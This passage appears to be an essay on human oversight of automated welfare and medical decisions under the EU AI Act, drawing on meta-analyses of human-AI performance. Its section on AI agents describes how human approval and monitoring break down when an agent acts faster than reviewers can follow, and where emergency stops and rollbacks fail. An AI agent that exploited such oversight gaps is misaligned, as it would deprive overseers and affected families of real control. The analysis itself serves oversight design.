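One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators did make the accident worse, but other people had designed the control room, and the plant's managers had kept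 the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

Green describes a similar case in Detroit, where police arrested a man because of a wrong facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work and said the technology had not failed, although by his own account the system was wrong 96% of the time.

The AI Act partly protects human overseers from blame by placing its duties on the provider and the deployer, although national law may still expose them to liability. The Act also can't stop officials from blaming overseers in public. For example, a mayor could tell the local newspaper that a caseworker should have read the payslips.

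Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) argue in *Better together?* that oversight helps to assign responsibility to people, since software cannot be liable. Elish's cases suggest that this is fair only if the person held responsible also had control. In a town hall that allows caseworkers two minutes per file, whoever set the rota, not the caseworker, has that control.

### The "warm body" and the purposes of review

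In *A Warm Body in the Loop* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto make a similar criticism of EU law. They argue that the AI Act, the GDPR and the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, all rely on people as a safeguard against automation, but may provide only the appearance of oversight. They think Article 14 presumes almost superhuman abilities, because it expects people to monitor, detect, interpret, intervene and decide when to stop a system. They attribute this to an unexamined trust in humans, whose flaws are at least familiar.

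A large workload can lead even a paid specialist to stop exercising judgment. *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) cites a 404 Media report that several contractors hired to grade AI answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading.

Schwemer and Koivisto also ask whether human involvement should be judged by the quality of decisions and their error rates or by something else. If review is only meant to reduce errors, a town hall can test whether it does and drop it where it doesn't. The town hall would have a reason to keep reviewers who don't improve accuracy if review served other purposes.

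Corrêa and colleagues propose empathy as one such purpose. In their example, a teacher talks to a student with poor marks and learns that he has been caring for his siblings. Dignity is another purpose, as a mother who loses her income may reasonably want a person to have considered her situation, even if a machine would have reached the same result. A person can also hear her objections and change the decision, which makes it easier to contest.

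These are good reasons for human involvement, but a caseworker who spends ten seconds on a score shows no empathy and hears no objections. Calling the family would serve these purposes better than checking its file. The town hall could call after a provisional refusal, without waiting for the family to ask for a review.

Article 14 supports these purposes only indirectly. The fundamental rights it protects include dignity, but the abilities it lists for overseers concern controlling the system rather than listening to the person affected. Human discretion can also harm fairness. Green cites studies in which American judges often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

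### When the system is more accurate than its reviewer

If software decides correctly more often than caseworkers do, the caseworkers' overrides may add more errors than they remove. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis in 2024 of 106 experiments, mostly with older, non-generative AI. People working with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

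*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that combining people with AI improved performance by 0.46 standard deviations where people outperformed the AI, and reduced it by 0.54 where the AI outperformed people. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that the losses occurred in decision-making tasks, while content creation showed gains, and that studies from 2022–23 showed no overall effect.

*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) reports one example from the meta-analysis in which AI alone was right 73% of the time, people with AI 69%, and people alone 55%. Whether human review improves accuracy depends on the alternative. With these figures, a town hall that decides without AI would gain 14 percentage points in accuracy by adding it, while one ready to automate fully would lose four by adding human reviewers.

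The pattern has persisted with generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse newer experiments, and by 26 October had 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also included AI working alone, people working with AI did worse, by 0.35 standard deviations, than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

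More than nine in ten of these results therefore cannot show whether the person added anything to the AI. The comparison is also slightly biased against the combinations, because the better performer in a small experiment may have been partly lucky. The experiments covered many kinds of work with AI, not only reviewing its decisions. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of a task. The researchers warn that this is only an association, but it suggests giving caseworkers the parts that the software does badly instead of having them check everything.

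On some medical tests, AI now does far better than doctors. On 22 October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system in which several AI agents ask questions, order tests and challenge each other's conclusions. It was right in 83.2% of 304 difficult cases, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians, according to *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026). On 325 emergency cases, the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%. In April, researchers at Harvard and Beth Israel reported that an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors, including on real emergency cases, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026).

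UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* points out that the physicians in Microsoft's study worked individually, and that the specialists and teams who usually handle such difficult cases did not take part. The cases came from real patients, but the step-by-step exchanges about them were simulated in writing. Even so, a gap of 47 percentage points is hard to dismiss, and it affects what overrides would achieve.

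Suppose the system diagnoses 1,000 difficult cases and gets 170 wrong. A physician reviews them and rejects half of the wrong diagnoses, or 85. If her own diagnosis is right 36% of the time, she corrects about 31. She does more harm than good if she also replaces more than 31 (under 4%) of the 830 correct diagnoses. The 36% is probably too high, because the cases the system gets wrong are likely to be hard for her too. A caseworker's task is easier in this respect if the only possible results are grant and refusal, because rejecting a wrong refusal then gives the right result.

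In cases like these, the calculation is a good reason for physicians not to override the system on a general impression, but a weaker reason for them not to check for faults that they can detect and the system can't, such as a blood sample from the wrong patient.

### Decisions without an agreed right answer

A medical case usually has a correct diagnosis, though it may be hard to establish. When clinicians reviewed 71 of the emergency cases used for Microsoft's benchmark, they corrected the reference diagnosis in 13, according to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis*.

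Many decisions about rights can't be checked against a correct answer. Suppose two families apply for aid and there is money for only one this month. One faces eviction, and the other has a sick child and no heating. Nobody can find out later which family should have come first. If a supplier advertises an AI system that ranks applicants as "90% accurate", that may only mean that its rankings agree with past caseworkers 90% of the time, and it could achieve that partly by copying their prejudices.

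The medical results therefore have little bearing on who should rank the families. They are more relevant to the facts behind the ranking. There is a correct figure for a family's income, and if software reads payslips better than people do, caseworkers should spend their time on other work. Whether the family's hardship justifies an exception to the rules is a matter of judgement.

Green's proposal makes a similar distinction. He would base an algorithm's role on how much discretion the decision needs and on how trustworthy rigorous tests have shown the algorithm to be:

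| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly people, with the algorithm's help only where research shows a benefit | People alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly people, with the algorithm's help only where research shows a benefit |

An AI system can change how a person uses her discretion even when she makes the final decision. Green describes experiments in which judges, law students and laypeople gave risk more weight relative to other considerations after seeing a risk score. A caseworker who sees an urgency score may likewise focus on what it measures and neglect other considerations. It may be safer to show her the facts without a score for the part of a decision that needs discretion.

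### Agents that take many linked actions

Suppose the town hall replaces its scoring system with an AI agent that uses databases and email and takes 12 actions per application, from requesting tax records to ordering the payment. At 600 applications a day, the agent would take 7,200 actions. If the three caseworkers had to approve each action in their combined 1,260 minutes, they would have 10.5 seconds for each.

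*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that sending every action to a reviewer satisfies the letter of Article 14 but defeats its purpose. It is doubtful that this satisfies even the letter, because Article 14(1) requires that people can oversee the system "effectively". *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that review gets worse when approval requests come too often or leave reviewers too little time.

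Checking only the final result can miss errors made along the way. If an agent takes 12 actions per file, each is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, all 12 are right in about 89% of files. A refusal letter can look normal even though the agent requested the wrong person's tax records ten steps earlier. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people have to supervise agents while they work, because output review does not reliably catch agents' errors and testing before deployment cannot cover every sequence of actions.

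Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, doubt that people can intervene as fast as an agent acts. An emergency stop works only if someone has anticipated which events should trigger it, and a rollback needs a safe state to return to. A town hall, for example, can cancel an agent's payment order the same evening, but it can't take back an email that told a landlord about a tenant's debts.

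Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that the Act does not require deployers to carry out the oversight measures that providers specify. That reading seems too narrow, because Article 26(1) requires deployers to follow the instructions for use, and Article 26(3) assumes they will implement the provider's measures.

Limits set in advance reduce the number of actions that people must review. In an example from *SARC* (2026), the software refers certain actions to a person and denies them if nobody answers within 600 seconds. This default protects a family if the blocked action is a refusal letter, but harms them if it is an urgent payment. If each request takes ten minutes to review, three caseworkers can answer only 18 an hour, and the software will deny the rest without anyone having read them.

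*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader limit adopted by Spain's AEPD, the "rule of 2". Under this rule, an agent without human oversight should not combine untrusted input, access to sensitive data and autonomous action that affects people. The town hall's agent would combine all three, since applicants can upload any document, the files contain health data, and a refusal affects the family. The town hall could let the agent collect documents and calculate incomes by itself, but require a caseworker's decision before the agent sends a letter or orders a payment.

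Article 14 does not require a person to approve every action. Monitoring could be enough if the overseer can recognise a problem and intervene before serious harm occurs. Preset limits alone probably would not be enough, because Article 14(1) requires that people be able to oversee the system while it is in use. The safest arrangement under the Act would combine limits with monitoring and require approval before actions that are hard to reverse. This is an interpretation. Nannini and colleagues found no guidance on agents from the AI Office as of early 2026. Under the GDPR, a refusal that the agent issues by itself is still a solely automated decision, however well someone monitors the agent.

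### Alternatives to the individual reviewer

Green would require an agency to assume that human oversight does not work until experiments show otherwise, and to run those experiments before deploying the system. The agency would first test laypeople, which is quick, and then the staff who will use the system. It would keep monitoring the staff after deployment, because judges' use of algorithms has changed over time.

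The town hall's experiment should compare caseworkers alone, the software alone, and both together. Without testing the software alone, the town hall might see that scores improve its caseworkers' decisions but miss how many correct scores the caseworkers reverse. Towns that buy the same system and staff it similarly could share the cost of the experiment.

Such experiments belong to the first stage of what Green calls *institutional oversight*. In the second stage, the public or an elected body must review and approve the agency's case for using the algorithm. His model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments can use surveillance technology only after a public report, a public meeting and the council's approval. A town council could similarly decide whether to score families at all, a decision a caseworker cannot make while processing a file. This would also place responsibility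 on people who control the budget.

But a council won't find the lodger's payslip, and a majority may approve a system that mainly burdens a minority. The Act's nearest equivalent to council approval is the fundamental rights impact assessment, but the town hall carries this out itself, without needing a council's consent. Corrêa and colleagues list the lack of provisions on organisational oversight as one of the Act's weaknesses.

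Automated checks supervised by people are better suited to errors that someone can describe in advance. Software could compare the name on every payslip with the names on the application, as reliably for the six-hundredth file as for the first, and hold any file where they don't match. Caseworkers could then examine the held files and a random sample of the others.

Unexpected errors would still get through, and a checking model similar to the scoring model might miss the same ones. Automation bias could also return if caseworkers assumed that any file the software had not held was correct.

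The remaining alternative is not to use the system. Green argues that if officials trust an algorithm so little that they want people to override it often, they should improve or abandon it. Without the system, the town hall would have to employ 15 caseworkers instead of three or make families wait longer. Those caseworkers would make mistakes too, and Schwemer and Koivisto warn against accepting flawed practices just because humans carry them out.

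The town hall could also drop only the urgency score, which it can't test because it has no right answers to compare it with. It could keep the software that extracts incomes, because it can check the results against the payslips.
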